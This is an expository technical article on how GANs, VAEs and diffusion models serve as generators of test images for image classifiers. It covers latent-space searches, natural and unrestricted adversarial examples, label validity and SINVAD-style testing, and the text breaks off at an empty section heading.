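# Generative models as test-input generators for image classifiers

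## Testing an image classifier with generated images

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that takes an image and outputs a probability for each class on a fixed list. The list may hold the ten digits, or the thousand kinds of object in the usual benchmark version of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The class with the highest probability is the classifier's prediction. Developers train the network on labelled images, then measure its accuracy on a held-out test set of images from the same source that were not used in training. Researchers in software testing also write test-input generators, programs that produce new images and search for ones on which the trained network (the classifier under test) fails. Many of these programs make their images with a generative model, a neural network trained to produce images that resemble those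 in a data set.

### What a held-out test set misses

Developers usually split their data into training and test images at random, so the test set contains many common sights and few or no rare ones. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) compares this with testing a program that crashes on one particular number, which random inputs will almost never include. As an illustration for images, it describes a network that separates faces from cars but fails when a nose and the colour red occur together. A photograph of a clown would expose the fault, but few test sets contain one. The paper also shows a real steering network that correctly turned left on one road image but turned right, into the guard rail, on a slightly darker copy.

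High accuracy gives little protection here. Pei and colleagues examined three classifiers that scored between 98.33 and 98.96 per cent on MNIST, a standard set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and DeepXplore still produced digits that the three did not all label the same way. Collecting more images helps, but *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) points out that people have to label them and that conditions after deployment may differ from anything in the collection.

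A program that generates test images removes the need to collect them, but each image still needs a correct label to check the classifier's answer against. Unlike the images in an existing test set, the new ones haven't been labelled by a person. Software testers call a source of correct answers an oracle, and the lack of one the oracle problem. People could label each new image, but this soon becomes impractical when the program makes thousands. Most test-input generators therefore carry a label over from something already known, and they differ mainly in how much they can change the image before that label becomes unreliable.

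### Changing the pixels of existing images

DeepXplore avoids labels through differential testing, an old technique for ordinary software in which testers give the same input to several programs that should do the same job and check whether their outputs differ. If they do, at least one program is wrong, but the test doesn't identify which one. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) therefore classifies the technique as a pseudo-oracle.

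The search starts from an unlabelled image $x$ that all the networks place in the same class $c$. DeepXplore picks one network $F_j$ at random and changes the pixels by gradient ascent, small steps in whichever direction most increases the sum

$$\sum_{k\neq j}F_k(x)[c]\;-\;\lambda_1F_j(x)[c]\;+\;\lambda_2 f_n(x).$$

Here $F_k(x)[c]$ is the probability that network $k$ assigns to class $c$. The first term keeps the other networks predicting the original class, while the second pushes the chosen network to predict a different one. The last term raises the output of a neuron $n$ that no test has yet activated, because Pei and colleagues wanted their tests to exercise as much of each network as possible. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ balance the three terms. To keep the changes plausible, DeepXplore is limited to making the whole image lighter or darker, covering one rectangle of it,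 or adding small dark patches that imitate dirt on a lens.

DeepXplore needs several networks for the same task and cannot detect a mistake that all of them share. *DLFuzz* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) needs only one network. It compares the network's predictions before and after a change too small for people to notice. If the predictions differ, at least one must be wrong, whatever the right label is. The objective, which is close to DeepXplore's, is to raise the probabilities of the runner-up classes, lower that of the original class and activate selected neurons. In one published example, the network classified a 9 as a 4 after the change, although the digit looked the same. Guo and colleagues inspected all 366 images DLFuzz produced and found none whose content had changed. They were checking their own system, but the result is credible because the changes were so small.

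Small changes keep the label correct, but they also limit what such a tester can find. Neither program will turn one handwritten 4 into a 4 in someone else's handwriting, with a different slant and thicker strokes. Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, classify both programs as robustness testing, which checks whether a classifier withstands disturbance of a known image. They distinguish these from programs that make new inputs to test how the classifier handles unfamiliar cases, which Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, call generalization testing.

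A tester can create new inputs by writing a description of the domain and varying it. For example, a digit can be described as a curve with a few control points, and moving the points gives a different digit. But somebody has to write the description, and Weißl and colleagues note that none is usually available for datasets as rich as ImageNet. A generative model learns a substitute from the images themselves. Testers use its generator, which turns a list of numbers, called a latent vector, into an image. The latent space is the set of all such vectors. In experiments by Maryam and colleagues, one generator made 784-pixel digits from 100 numbers, and another made ImageNet pictures with 150,528 colour values from 128 numbers. A small random change to the pixels of a 4 adds speckle, whereas a small random change to its latent vector can alter slant, width and stroke together. The result often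 still looks like handwriting, though human checks have found many that do not.

### How three kinds of generative model make an image

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the generative adversarial network, or GAN. It consists of two networks. The generator $G$ turns a latent vector $z$ into an image $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes an image and outputs the probability that it came from the training data. Both are trained on one quantity, which the discriminator's updates increase and the generator's updates decrease:

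$$\min_G\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))].$$

The first expectation is large when $D$ assigns real images a high probability of being real, and the second is large when $D$ assigns generated images a low probability of being real. Training alternates between two steps. The program first draws a batch of random latent vectors and a batch of real images, and adjusts the weights of $D$ to raise the quantity. It then draws new latent vectors and adjusts the weights of $G$ to lower the quantity, using the gradient computed back through $D$ to determine how each generated image should change. Early in training, $D$ separates real from generated images so easily that this gradient almost vanishes, so Goodfellow and colleagues recommend training $G$ to maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead.

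"Generative Adversarial Nets" proves that with unlimited capacity, the game between the generator $G$ and the discriminator $D$ has its optimum where the generated images follow exactly the distribution of the real ones and $D$ outputs ½ everywhere. The proof doesn't guarantee this for real networks. In a known failure called mode collapse, $G$ maps many different latent vectors to nearly the same image. If $G$ never makes a 4 with a closed top, a tester can't find out how the classifier handles one by searching the latent space.

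The discriminator is not needed after training. To make an image, the program draws a latent vector $z$ from a fixed distribution, usually a normal one, and passes it through $G$ once. A conditional GAN also takes a class label as input, so the tester can request a specific class, such as the digit 4. An ordinary GAN has no component that maps a given image back to its latent vector.

The variational autoencoder, or VAE, has such a part from the start. In the version by Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, an encoder takes an image $x$ and outputs two lists of numbers, a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for each entry of the latent vector. The program draws random noise $\epsilon$ from a standard normal distribution and forms $z=\mu+\sigma\epsilon$, entry by entry. A decoder, which is the generator here, then turns $z$ into a distribution over images.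 Training adjusts both networks to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)]\;-\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term is the reconstruction term. It is high when the decoder, given a latent vector that the encoder proposed for $x$, assigns high probability to $x$ itself. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the encoder's distribution $q(z|x)$ lies from a fixed prior $p(z)$, here the standard normal. For normal distributions it has a closed form,

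$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\tfrac12\sum_j\left(\mu_j^2+\sigma_j^2-1-\log\sigma_j^2\right),$$

which is zero when every mean is 0 and every deviation is 1. Without this term the encoder could scatter the training images over distant points and leave the space between them meaningless. The KL term pulls them together around the origin, and the noise in $z$ forces the decoder to give sensible images for a whole neighbourhood of each point. Writing $z$ as $\mu+\sigma\epsilon$ also lets gradients pass from the decoder into the encoder despite the random draw.

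A VAE generates a new image by drawing $z$ from the prior and decoding it once. A tester can also start from an existing image by encoding it, for example an image of a 4 from the test set whose label somebody has already checked. The drawback is that VAE images often look less realistic than GAN images, as Maryam and colleagues observe.

A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise in many small steps. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, define a fixed process that adds a little Gaussian noise to a training image $x_0$ at each of $T=1000$ steps, until hardly anything but noise remains. No network takes part in this half, and a shortcut gives the noisy image at any step $t$ directly:

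$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks from nearly 1 towards 0 as $t$ grows. To train, the program picks a random image, a random step and random noise $\epsilon$, mixes them by this formula, and asks a network $\epsilon_\theta$ to predict the noise from the mixture. The loss is the squared error $\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\|^2$. To generate, it begins with pure noise $x_T$ and repeatedly subtracts a scaled part of the predicted noise, which leads from $x_T$ to $x_{T-1}$ and eventually to an image.

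In the original sampler, each of these steps except the last also adds fresh noise. *Understanding DDPM Latent Codes Through Optimal Transport* (2022) notes that there is therefore no single latent space. The same $x_T$ can produce very different images, so a tester who changes $x_T$ slightly cannot tell what effect the change had. *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2020) introduces DDIM, a sampler that avoids this problem by adding no noise after the start. It works with an already trained model and makes the image a fixed function of $x_T$, which can then serve as the latent vector. DDIM can also run backwards, as *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (2021) describes, to find the latent vector for a real photograph. This is more accurate with more steps. On test images from CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs in ten classes, *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*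 reports that the reconstruction error falls from 0.014 with 10 steps to 0.0001 with 1000.

The latent vector $x_T$ here has one entry for every value in the image $x_0$. Stable Diffusion, a widely used model that takes a text prompt, shortens this vector by denoising a compressed code and decoding the result at the end. Both approaches need many passes through a network to generate one image, while a GAN or a VAE needs one.

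To compare generative models, researchers commonly use the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced. The calculation passes a set of generated images and a set of real ones through Inception, a network trained on ImageNet, and takes the mean and covariance of its internal features for each set. With means $m$ and $m_w$ and covariances $C$ and $C_w$,

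$$\mathrm{FID}=\|m-m_w\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(C+C_w-2(CC_w)^{1/2}\big).$$

A lower FID is better. Heusel and colleagues degraded face photographs with increasing amounts of noise, blur, black rectangles, swirls or mixed-in ImageNet pictures, and FID rose with the degree of damage in each case. The score also depends on which real images are used for comparison. The CIFAR-10 model by Ho and colleagues scored 3.17 against the training images and 5.24 against the test images. Because FID describes a set of images, a generator with an excellent score can still produce a single image that no one recognises, and a search for classifier failures is quite likely to find it.

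### From a 4 towards a 9

The decision boundary of a classifier is the set of inputs for which its two (or more) top classes have equal probability. An image on or close to this boundary is a boundary input. Testers of ordinary software have long concentrated on boundaries. To test a method that adds two integers, in an example by Weißl and colleagues, they would try five values for each integer: the smallest allowed, the next one up, one in the middle, the second largest and the largest. This makes 25 pairs. Images have no such list of boundary values, so the tester has to find the boundary by monitoring the classifier's probabilities. In a targeted search, the tester chooses the class on the other side of the boundary in advance, such as 9 for a seed image that shows a 4, while an untargeted search accepts any class other than the seed's.

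Suppose a classifier correctly labels a generated image of a 4 with an open top, and a program shifts the image's latent vector step by step until the classifier predicts 9. This process could produce any of three quite different images.

In one generated image, the two upper strokes lean towards each other but a clear gap remains, and people still see a 4. The image is valid, meaning that people recognise it as belonging to the classifier's domain (here, handwritten digits). It is also label-preserving, because people still assign it to the intended class, so the classifier has made a mistake.

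In another image, the gap at the top of the 4 has closed, and people see a 9. The image is still valid, since validity does not depend on which class people choose, but it no longer preserves the label. The classifier's output, 9, is correct, but the test program records a failure because it still uses the label 4 from the start of the search.

The latent vector may also have moved into a region that the generator wasn't trained on, so that the strokes break up into a smudge. People see no digit in the image, so it is invalid. The classifier still returns 9, because it has ten outputs and none for "not a digit". This isn't a misclassification, since the image has no correct label.

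Maryam and colleagues show three images of these sorts, all of which digit classifiers got "wrong". Only the first sort clearly counts against the classifier, but a program that compares predictions with the seed's label cannot distinguish it from the other two. Boundary inputs can also be truly ambiguous, such as a shape between the open 4 and the closed 9 that people would also disagree about. A classifier that splits its probability evenly on such an input is behaving as it should.

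### Searching the latent space

Most of the search methods are evolutionary. They keep a population of candidates, score them, and breed the next population from the best. The program by Maryam and colleagues is a simple example. It begins with a seed, a latent vector whose image should show a known class. For a VAE, the seed is the encoding of a labelled test image. For a GAN, it is a random vector together with the requested class, and for a diffusion model, a random vector together with a text prompt. The oracle problem therefore recurs at the seed stage for GANs and diffusion models, because no person has looked at the seed. The program only checks that the classifier under test predicts the requested class, and discards the seed if it doesn't.

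Mutation then makes 25 variants of the seed. It adds random noise to the latent vector,

$$z'=z+\delta\,\epsilon,\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,1)^d,$$

with $d$ the length of the vector and $\delta$ the step size. The generator renders each variant, the classifier labels the images, and a fitness function scores them:

$$\text{fitness}(x)=\sigma_{\text{expected}}(x)-\max_{i\neq\text{expected}}\sigma_i(x),$$

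where $\sigma_i(x)$ is the classifier's probability for class $i$. Lower is fitter. If the classifier gives the seed 0.90 for 4 and 0.07 for 9, the fitness is 0.83. A variant at 0.51 and 0.47 has 0.04 and sits close to the boundary. One at 0.44 and 0.53 has −0.09, which means a misclassification, and the search stops there. A program that wants boundary inputs would aim for zero instead.

As long as no variant's fitness falls below zero, the ten fittest variants become parents. Crossover cuts two parents' vectors at the same random position and joins the first part of one to the second part of the other. The child might combine the narrow top of one 4 with the short stem of another, for example. Mutation then makes a further small change to the child. If a round brings no improvement, the program doubles $\delta$ to escape a dead end, and it resets $\delta$ once fitness improves again. It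 also clips every entry of the child's vector to the range seen during the generator's training to prevent smudges, though this does not always work.

The search uses only the classifier's output probabilities. A query is one run of the classifier on one image, and the query budget is the number of queries the tester allows. Maryam and colleagues allow about 6,250 queries per seed, with 25 candidates in each of at most 250 rounds. Each query requires generating an image first, so the search takes a long time with diffusion models, which sample slowly.

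The fitness function doesn't measure whether a person would still see a 4. Selection favours any change that moves the probabilities, and closing the top of the digit does so at least as well as finding a real weakness of the classifier. The generator reduces this problem to the extent that it makes only believable digits. Some programs also penalise distance from the seed, which helps keep the label correct but brings the search back towards small changes like those DLFuzz makes. Merabishvili and colleagues describe the general tension between validity and diversity.

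These searches vary only the latent vector and leave the generator's weights fixed, so a tester can reuse the same generator on any classifier for the same kind of image, running a new search each time. Alternatively, a tester can train the generator against the classifier under test. The training loss then combines the usual term, which rewards realism, with one that is low when the classifier is unsure about the generated images. After such training, randomly drawn latent vectors should tend to give difficult images without a search for each seed. But the two terms can conflict, since an easy way to make a classifier unsure is to generate unrealistic images. The generator is also fitted to one classifier, so a tester who retrains that classifier may have to retrain the generator as well.

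## Natural adversarial examples found in a GAN's latent space

Two papers from 2017 and 2018 searched a GAN's latent space for images that a classifier gets wrong. Both came out of research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, usually by too little to notice, to make a classifier fail. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), a standard way to make them, changes every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction raises the classifier's error. On a handwritten digit, the result looks like speckle. Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017) objected in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples* that a classifier is unlikely to encounter such speckle in use, and that it does little to help developers understand why the prediction changed. They wanted an altered digit that a person might have written.

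### From a real image to a latent vector

Their generator $G$ belongs to a Wasserstein GAN, or WGAN. This has a critic $C$ in place of the discriminator. The critic outputs a score where the discriminator would output a probability, and training solves

$$\min_G\max_C\;\mathbb{E}_{x}[C(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{z}[C(G(z))].$$

That quantity is the gap between the average scores of real and generated images. This version trains more stably than the original GAN.

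To start from a real image, Zhao and colleagues also needed the latent vector that belongs to it, which a GAN does not supply. They therefore trained a further network, the inverter $I$, to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\|G(I(x))-x\|+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\|z-I(G(z))\|,$$

with $\lambda=1$ for images. The first term is small when a real image survives the trip to a latent vector and back. The second makes the trip in the other direction, from a random latent vector to an image and back, and so keeps the inverter's outputs close to the normal distribution on which the generator trained. Without it, the inverter could return a vector that rebuilds the image well but whose neighbours all decode to smudges.

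For a real image $x$ and a classifier $f$, the method looks for

$$z^*=\arg\min_{\tilde z}\|\tilde z-I(x)\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(G(\tilde z))\neq f(x),$$

the nearest latent vector whose image changes the prediction. The test image is $x^*=G(z^*)$. Any other class will do, so the search is untargeted, and since $z^*$ is the nearest such vector, its image is a boundary input. Like DLFuzz, the method needs no labels, but it doesn't stop at changes too small to see: the search keeps going outwards until some prediction changes.

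### A range that shrinks

The simpler of the two search algorithms samples 5,000 random noise vectors with lengths between 0 and 0.01, adds each to $I(x)$, generates the images and queries the classifier. If no prediction changes, it tries lengths between 0.01 and 0.02, and continues in steps of 0.01 until one does. Reaching a distance of 1.61, the average for one classifier in the experiments, takes 161 rounds, or about 800,000 generated images for one seed, whereas Maryam and colleagues allowed about 6,250.

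The faster algorithm works from the outside in:

1. Set an inner limit $l=0$ and a generous outer limit $r$.
2. Sample noise vectors with lengths between $l$ and $r$, add each to $I(x)$, generate the images and query the classifier.
3. If any prediction has changed, keep the closest vector that changed it, set $r$ to its distance and put $l$ back to 0. If none has, move $l$ halfway towards $r$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until $l$ and $r$ almost meet.
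5. Sample thin shells just inside $r$, one after another. When a shell contains a changed prediction, set $r$ to the new distance. After a fixed number of shells in a row without one, return the closest vector found.

One of the published digits is a 5 that LeNet, a small convolutional network from 1998, classifies as a 3 once its vertical stroke fades. The simpler search produced that image. A run of the faster search might go as follows, with invented distances. The outer limit starts at 4, and the first batch contains several images that LeNet no longer classifies as 5, the closest at 2.6. The next batch, sampled between 0 and 2.6, contains a "3" at 1.9. Every image sampled between 0 and 1.9 is still classified as a 5, so the program samples only between 0.95 and 1.9 and finds a "3" at 1.7. The range then resets to 0 to 1.7. Further batches find nothing closer, so the inner limit rises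 to 0.85, then 1.275, then about 1.49, and continues toward the outer limit. Just before the two meet, the search finds a last "3" at 1.69, with the vertical stroke slightly less faded than before.

Zhao and colleagues measured a fourfold speed-up with similar results. A few thousand samples still leave most of a 64-dimensional shell unexplored, so the distance found is only an upper bound on the true minimum. The search uses only the predicted class, so it can test classifiers that have no gradients. It doesn't require a GAN either. Zhao and colleagues suggest a VAE as a replacement, and SINVAD, a later test-input generator, searches a VAE's latent space.

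### Digits, churches and towers

For MNIST, Zhao and colleagues trained a WGAN with 64-number latent vectors on the 60,000 training images. They compared two classifiers, a random forest of five decision trees that vote, with 90.45 per cent test accuracy, and LeNet, with 98.71 per cent. Over 100 test images, ten per digit, the average latent distance to a changed prediction was 1.24 for the forest and 1.61 for LeNet, and the distance was larger for LeNet on 78 per cent of the images. A vector drawn from a 64-dimensional standard normal distribution typically has a length of about 8, so the average distances are 15 to 20 per cent of that length.

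They then trained 80 classifiers with different layer sizes, regularization and amounts of training data, and found a strong correlation between test accuracy and average distance. They concluded that the distance could be used to estimate a classifier's accuracy without labelled data. *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* (Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis, 2020) later found a similar pattern on larger images of faces, bedrooms and churches. Fooling the more accurate classifiers again took longer moves in latent space, but fooling classifiers trained to withstand pixel noise did not. This suggests that latent search measures something other than robustness to pixel changes.

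The other image task had two classes, churches and towers, from the LSUN collection of scene photographs. The WGAN trained on 126,227 images of each, reduced to 64×64 pixels, and the classifier reached only 71.3 per cent accuracy, where guessing gives 50. To change the classifier's answer from "church" to "tower", the search sharpened roofs, narrowed buildings or changed a tree into a tower. Zhao and colleagues rightly call these changes natural for the domain, but a picture in which a tree has become a tower does show a tower, so the classifier's new answer is arguably right. The paper shows eight pairs of pictures for this task and reports no distances or human judgements.

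"Generating Natural Adversarial Examples" reports a small human study on the digits, with 20 originals, one altered version of each per classifier and 13 responses to each question. People judged the images made against the random forest to look handwritten in 88 per cent of responses, and those made against LeNet in 71 per cent. When asked which of the two was closer to the original, they chose the forest's image 87 per cent of the time. In a separate comparison, they found the latent-space changes more natural than FGSM's in 78 per cent of cases. People were not asked which digit each image showed, so the study supports the claim that most of the images are valid but leaves open how many preserve the label. The gap between 88 and 71 per cent also points to a practical difficulty, since the search has to go further to fool a more accurate classifier, and the resulting images look less like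 handwriting.

### Images without an original

Song, Shu and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, generated adversarial images without starting from a real image. In their example, an attacker limited to small changes can put stickers on an existing stop sign, but one who manufactures a new sign can also change the font and size, and drivers will still see a stop sign.

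They define the difference exactly. Let $o(x)$ be the label that people give to an image, defined only on the set $\mathcal{O}$ of images that look realistic to people, and let $f(x)$ be the classifier's prediction. An adversarial example of the older, perturbation-based kind is an image $x$ in $\mathcal{O}$ for which some test image $x'$ satisfies

$$\|x-x'\|\le\epsilon\quad\text{and}\quad f(x')=o(x')=o(x)\neq f(x).$$

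An unrestricted adversarial example is any $x$ in $\mathcal{O}$ with $o(x)\neq f(x)$, or, in testing terms, any valid input that the classifier gets wrong.

No choice of $\epsilon$ makes the first definition equivalent to the second. The norm is often the largest change to any single pixel, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. If the stem of a white 4 on a black background is drawn a few pixels further to the right, some pixels change from 0 to 1. Only a bound of 1 would admit the new 4, but that bound admits every possible image. Under norms that add up the changes over all pixels, shifting a whole 4 sideways is a larger change than turning it into a 9 with a thin stroke across its open top, even though the shifted digit is still a 4.

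Once the bound on pixels is gone, something else has to keep the image in its class. Song and colleagues used an auxiliary classifier GAN, or AC-GAN, a conditional GAN $g(z,y)$ with an extra network $c$ that predicts the class of real and generated images. Training adjusts the generator until its images look real to the critic and $c$ recognises the requested class in them. To make a 4 that the classifier under test labels 9, the program requests a 4 ($y_s$), draws a random latent vector $z^0$ with $m$ entries and adjusts it by gradient descent. Let $x=g(z,y_s)$ be the current image and $d_i=|z_i-z_i^0|$ the distance that entry $i$ has moved. The descent minimises

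$$-\log f(y_t\mid x)\;+\;\lambda_1\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_i\max(0,\,d_i-\epsilon)\;-\;\lambda_2\log c(y_s\mid x).$$

Here $f(y_t\mid x)$ is the probability that the classifier under test assigns to the target class, 9. The first term falls as that probability rises. For an untargeted search, the program uses the most probable wrong class instead. Both searches require the classifier's gradients.

The second term keeps $z$ near its starting point. Here $\epsilon$ applies in latent space, and each entry of $z$ may move by up to $\epsilon$ without penalty. With $\epsilon=0.1$, an entry that moves by 0.07 adds nothing to the sum and one that moves by 0.3 adds 0.2. The term is included for variety, because without it searches from different starting points might all end at the same image.

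The third term is low when the auxiliary classifier is confident that the image shows a 4. The hope is that its mistakes differ from those of the classifier under test. But an image it accepts may still look unrealistic to people, as *AT-GAN* (2019) points out. Song and colleagues set $\lambda_2$ to 0 on MNIST, so only the requested label and the short distance kept a digit in its class. They used 100 for the other two data sets. One variant also adds a little trainable noise to every pixel. The AC-GAN's weights stay fixed during the search in all versions, whereas the later system GASTeN trains the generator against the classifier under test.

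### What people saw in the images

Song and colleagues had five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, label each image with a class or "N/A", and used the majority choice. On real MNIST digits, the majority choice matched the official label 99.6 per cent of the time. The need for reliable human labels influenced the choice of datasets. They used MNIST, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and CelebA (photographs of celebrities, here classed as female or male), but not CIFAR-10 or the clothing images of Fashion-MNIST, because those classes are more ambiguous for the workers.

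The first experiment used two MNIST classifiers with certified defences. For changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, mathematical proofs limited an attacker's success rate to 35.0 per cent for one classifier and 5.8 per cent for the other. The program made 1,000 images per digit against each classifier, all misclassified by design, and workers assigned 86.6 and 88.8 per cent of them, respectively, to the intended digit. Song and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't break the defences, because the proofs cover only small pixel changes. One NIPS reviewer of *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018) still called the comparison somewhat misleading.

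Targeted searches gave similar figures against classifiers hardened by adversarial training (training on adversarial examples). The program made 100 images for each ordered pair of classes, or 9,000 for each digit set but only 200 for the faces.

| Data set | Assigned to the intended class, no pixel noise | With pixel noise |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| SVHN | 84.2% | 91.6% |
| CelebA | 91.1% | 86.7% |

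Song and colleagues present these percentages as success rates, but the remainder matters just as much to a tester. Between 8 and 16 per cent of the images that the program would report as failures did not show the intended class, according to most workers. Acceptance also varied widely between digits. For images generated against the two certified classifiers, workers accepted about 97 and 96 per cent of the intended 8s but only 48.3 and 57.3 per cent of the intended 1s, perhaps because one extra mark easily turns a 1 into another digit. All five workers agreed on only about half of the images, so many of the accepted ones may be close to ambiguous.

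The images that passed this check do count against the classifier. People could read these digits, and other networks also classified most of them correctly. When Song and colleagues tested the verified MNIST images on a network with the same architecture but no adversarial training, it classified 95.1 per cent of them correctly. The two certified classifiers classified 77.1 and 84.3 per cent correctly.

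The results for realism were weaker. When people saw a generated digit beside a real one, they identified the generated one 77 to 78 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. One NIPS reviewer thought the samples looked distorted, and another doubted that the method would work on ImageNet because it was then hard to generate large, complex images with a GAN.

### Does a short move keep the meaning?

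Both methods assume that an image keeps its class if its latent vector moves only a little. Zhao and colleagues say so openly, and add that with larger moves they did see images that appeared to belong to another class. Song and colleagues offer an argument for the assumption. Take an $n\times m$ matrix $W$ with independent random entries no larger than $K$, and change each of its $m$ inputs by at most $\epsilon$. Then, with probability $1-\delta$, the average change over the $n$ outputs is at most

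$$4\epsilon K\sqrt{\frac{m\,(m\log 2+\log\frac1\delta)}{n}}+\epsilon Km.$$

The bound grows with the number of inputs and shrinks with the number of outputs. A generator has few inputs and many outputs, while a classifier has many inputs and few outputs. If the networks behave like such matrices, a small change in the latent vector disturbs the generator less than the classifier. In that case, when the prediction stops matching the requested label, the classifier is more likely to be at fault. Song and colleagues call the assumptions strong and have no proof for non-linear networks.

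Measurements on real generators make the argument look doubtful. In *The Geometry of Deep Generative Image Models and its Applications*, Wang and Ponce (2021) defined the distance between two latent vectors as the perceptual difference between their images, computed from a trained network's internal features. For a small move $\delta z$, the squared distance is approximately $\delta z^{\top}H\,\delta z$. The eigenvectors of the matrix $H$ are directions in latent space, and each eigenvalue measures how fast the image changes along its direction. In the GANs they examined, the eigenvalues spanned 5 to 10 orders of magnitude. Since the formula gives a squared distance, steps of equal length can differ in their effect on the image by a factor of roughly 300 to 100,000. Moves along the fastest directions changed attributes such as the class of an object or the sex or age of a face. For moves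 along the slowest directions, over half of the people tested saw no change.

Wang and Ponce found the pattern in every GAN they tried, though they did not examine the digit GANs of the two earlier papers. They say it is easy to overlook because a random direction mixes directions that change the image quickly with ones that change it slowly, so most random directions change the image at similar rates. This may be why average distance worked as a gauge for Zhao and colleagues, who sampled at random. Gradient descent can single out the fast directions, and a limit on latent distance won't stop it from using one that changes the class.

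*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) reports that moving in a straight line between two latent vectors in StyleGAN2, a generator of realistic photographs, produced images of ambiguous class with deformed textures. Images stayed coherent along paths that followed a perceptual distance computed with a classifier trained to resist adversarial changes. *Generating Adversarial Attacks in the Latent Space* (2023) started from nine MNIST images of a 4 and searched for versions that a classifier would label 9. In the features of the GAN's discriminator, most of the altered images moved along a clear path from the 4s towards the 9s. This is consistent with the search partly turning the 4s into actual 9s, but it doesn't prove that people would see a 9.

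A possible remedy is to give each class its own generator. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, noted that a latent space does not guarantee perceptual similarity. They therefore trained a separate VAE-GAN hybrid for each class, so that a search starting from an 8 could use only what the model had learned from 8s. The resulting changes were mostly as intended, such as an 8 that lost its tail. They regard failures on such images as ordinary generalization errors, and training on these images improved accuracy on new ones. But a class-specific model can still produce images that don't belong to its class, and Stutz and colleagues show one example, a misshapen letter A.

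Buzhinsky and colleagues also used a separate model for each class. The smallest latent changes that altered the prediction were 5 to 10 per cent of the length of a typical latent vector on CelebA, but 30 to 37 per cent on MNIST, which was enough to leave the region in which the generator had trained. About half of the CelebA images produced by these smallest changes had visible artefacts when the search began from a latent vector shortened by 10.6 per cent. Shortening it by 29.3 per cent gave better images, but also moved each face closer to an average member of its class.

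## SINVAD and manifold-based testing with variational autoencoders

A VAE's encoder maps a real image to a latent vector, so a VAE doesn't need an extra network like Zhao and colleagues' inverter. In 2020, two groups of software-testing researchers built test-input generators on VAEs. One group's program generates images of a chosen class and looks for ones that the classifier gets wrong. The other, SINVAD, starts from a real image and looks for the closest image on the other side of the decision boundary.

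### Learning the manifold

There are $256^{784}$ possible greyscale images of 28×28 pixels, and almost all of them look like static. In *Manifold-based Test Generation for Image Classifiers*, Byun, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2020) start from the common assumption that meaningful images lie close to a manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. They train a VAE to learn this surface from the training images and then look for test images on it.

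They use a conditional VAE, whose encoder and decoder also receive the class label. The program can therefore specify the label 4 and treat it as the correct answer for the generated image, as Song and colleagues did with their AC-GAN. They also train a second VAE on the latent vectors of the first. The KL term matches the encodings to the standard normal distribution only roughly, so a vector drawn from that distribution will sometimes be far from any training image's encoding, and the decoder may turn it into a poor image. The second VAE learns the actual distribution of the encodings. To make an image, the program takes a vector $u$, the second decoder turns $u$ into a latent vector $z$, and the first decoder turns $z$ into pixels.

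The program picks a class at random, obtains a $u$, makes the image and queries the classifier. If the prediction differs from the requested class, it stores the image as a failure, unless $u$ lies too close to that of an earlier failure with the same label. The simplest way to obtain $u$ is to draw it at random. The alternative is to search for a $u$ with a high value of

$$C(u)=w_1\,\frac{e^{\sigma(u)}-1}{e^{\sigma(u)}+1}\;+\;w_2\sum_i e^{-u_i^2}.$$

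Here $\sigma(u)$ is the classifier's uncertainty about the image. To estimate it, the program runs the classifier on the image many times with dropout, which switches off a different random selection of neurons on each run, and measures how much the output varies. The fraction maps this number to the range from 0 to 1. The second term favours plausible images and is largest when every entry of $u$ is 0. Without it, uncertainty would draw the search towards regions with few training images. In a two-dimensional latent space, the normal density is 0.0585 at the point (1, 1) but only about 0.00002 at (3, 3). Byun and colleagues set the weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ by trial.

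The plausibility term is a weak substitute for the density because it adds the entries' contributions, whereas the density multiplies them. Moving one of 32 entries from 0 to 3 lowers the sum by about 3 per cent but makes the density 90 times smaller. A search can therefore push a few entries far from 0 with only a small drop in the plausibility term.

Byun and colleagues maximise $C(u)$ by particle swarm optimisation. A swarm of candidate vectors moves through the latent space, and each candidate's velocity depends on its own course and that of the rest of the swarm.

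### Random draws against the search

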